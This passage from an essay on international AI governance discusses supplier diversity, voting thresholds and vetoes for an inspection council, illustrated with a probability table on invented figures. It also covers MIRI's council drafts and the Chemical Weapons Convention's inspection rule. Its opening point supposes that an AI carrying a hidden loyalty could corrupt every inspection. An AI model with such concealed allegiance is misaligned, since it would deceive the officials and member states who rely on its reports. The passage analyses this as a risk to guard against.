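- **Several suppliers.** If one company supplied all the AI that a body used to inspect others, a hidden loyalty in that AI could corrupt every inspection. Buying from competing developers in different countries would reduce the danger, though it would cost more.

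National safeguards also rely on legislatures, opposition parties and courts that can investigate a leader. An international body has no opposition party and often no court, so members would have to create substitutes. This is a reason to take seriously Forethought's first recommendation on centralising AI development, which is to avoid it unless other risks make it necessary.

### What vetoes and exits cost

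Every veto that stops an unfair penalty can also stop a fair one. Suppose that a body with five members is voting on whether to punish one of them. The accused member always votes no. Each of the other four has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a justified penalty and a 30 per cent chance of supporting an unjustified one, and they decide independently. With these invented figures, the results are:

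| Votes needed | Chance that a justified penalty passes | Chance that an unjustified penalty passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 95% | 8% |
| 4 of 5 | 66% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 0% |

Requiring four votes instead of three prevents most unjustified penalties, but also almost a third of justified ones. Requiring all five makes it impossible to punish any member. Real governments don't decide independently, and a bloc of allies could make a majority vote much less safe than it appears in the table.

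MIRI has proposed councils both with and without vetoes. An earlier draft, *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, had a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. Each member had one vote and none had a veto, so a majority could approve the inspection of a suspected site. The version that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has a two-member council, and either member can block an inspection. The first design would restrain the United States and China better, but they would be more likely to join the second.

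A charter can set different voting rules for different actions. Inspecting a site does much less harm than seizing its chips, so it can require fewer votes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection that one member requests of another even goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and neither country takes part in that decision. MIRI's draft cites this convention as its model for inspections but requires its own council to agree unanimously before one can begin.

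An AI body could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for inspections, require a large majority for penalties and let each member refuse any new power over its own territory. That would make cheating easier to expose without making the body much easier to abuse. The strongest countries could still escape punishment by refusing to cooperate or by leaving. Surprise inspections also happen only if a government requests one, and no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.
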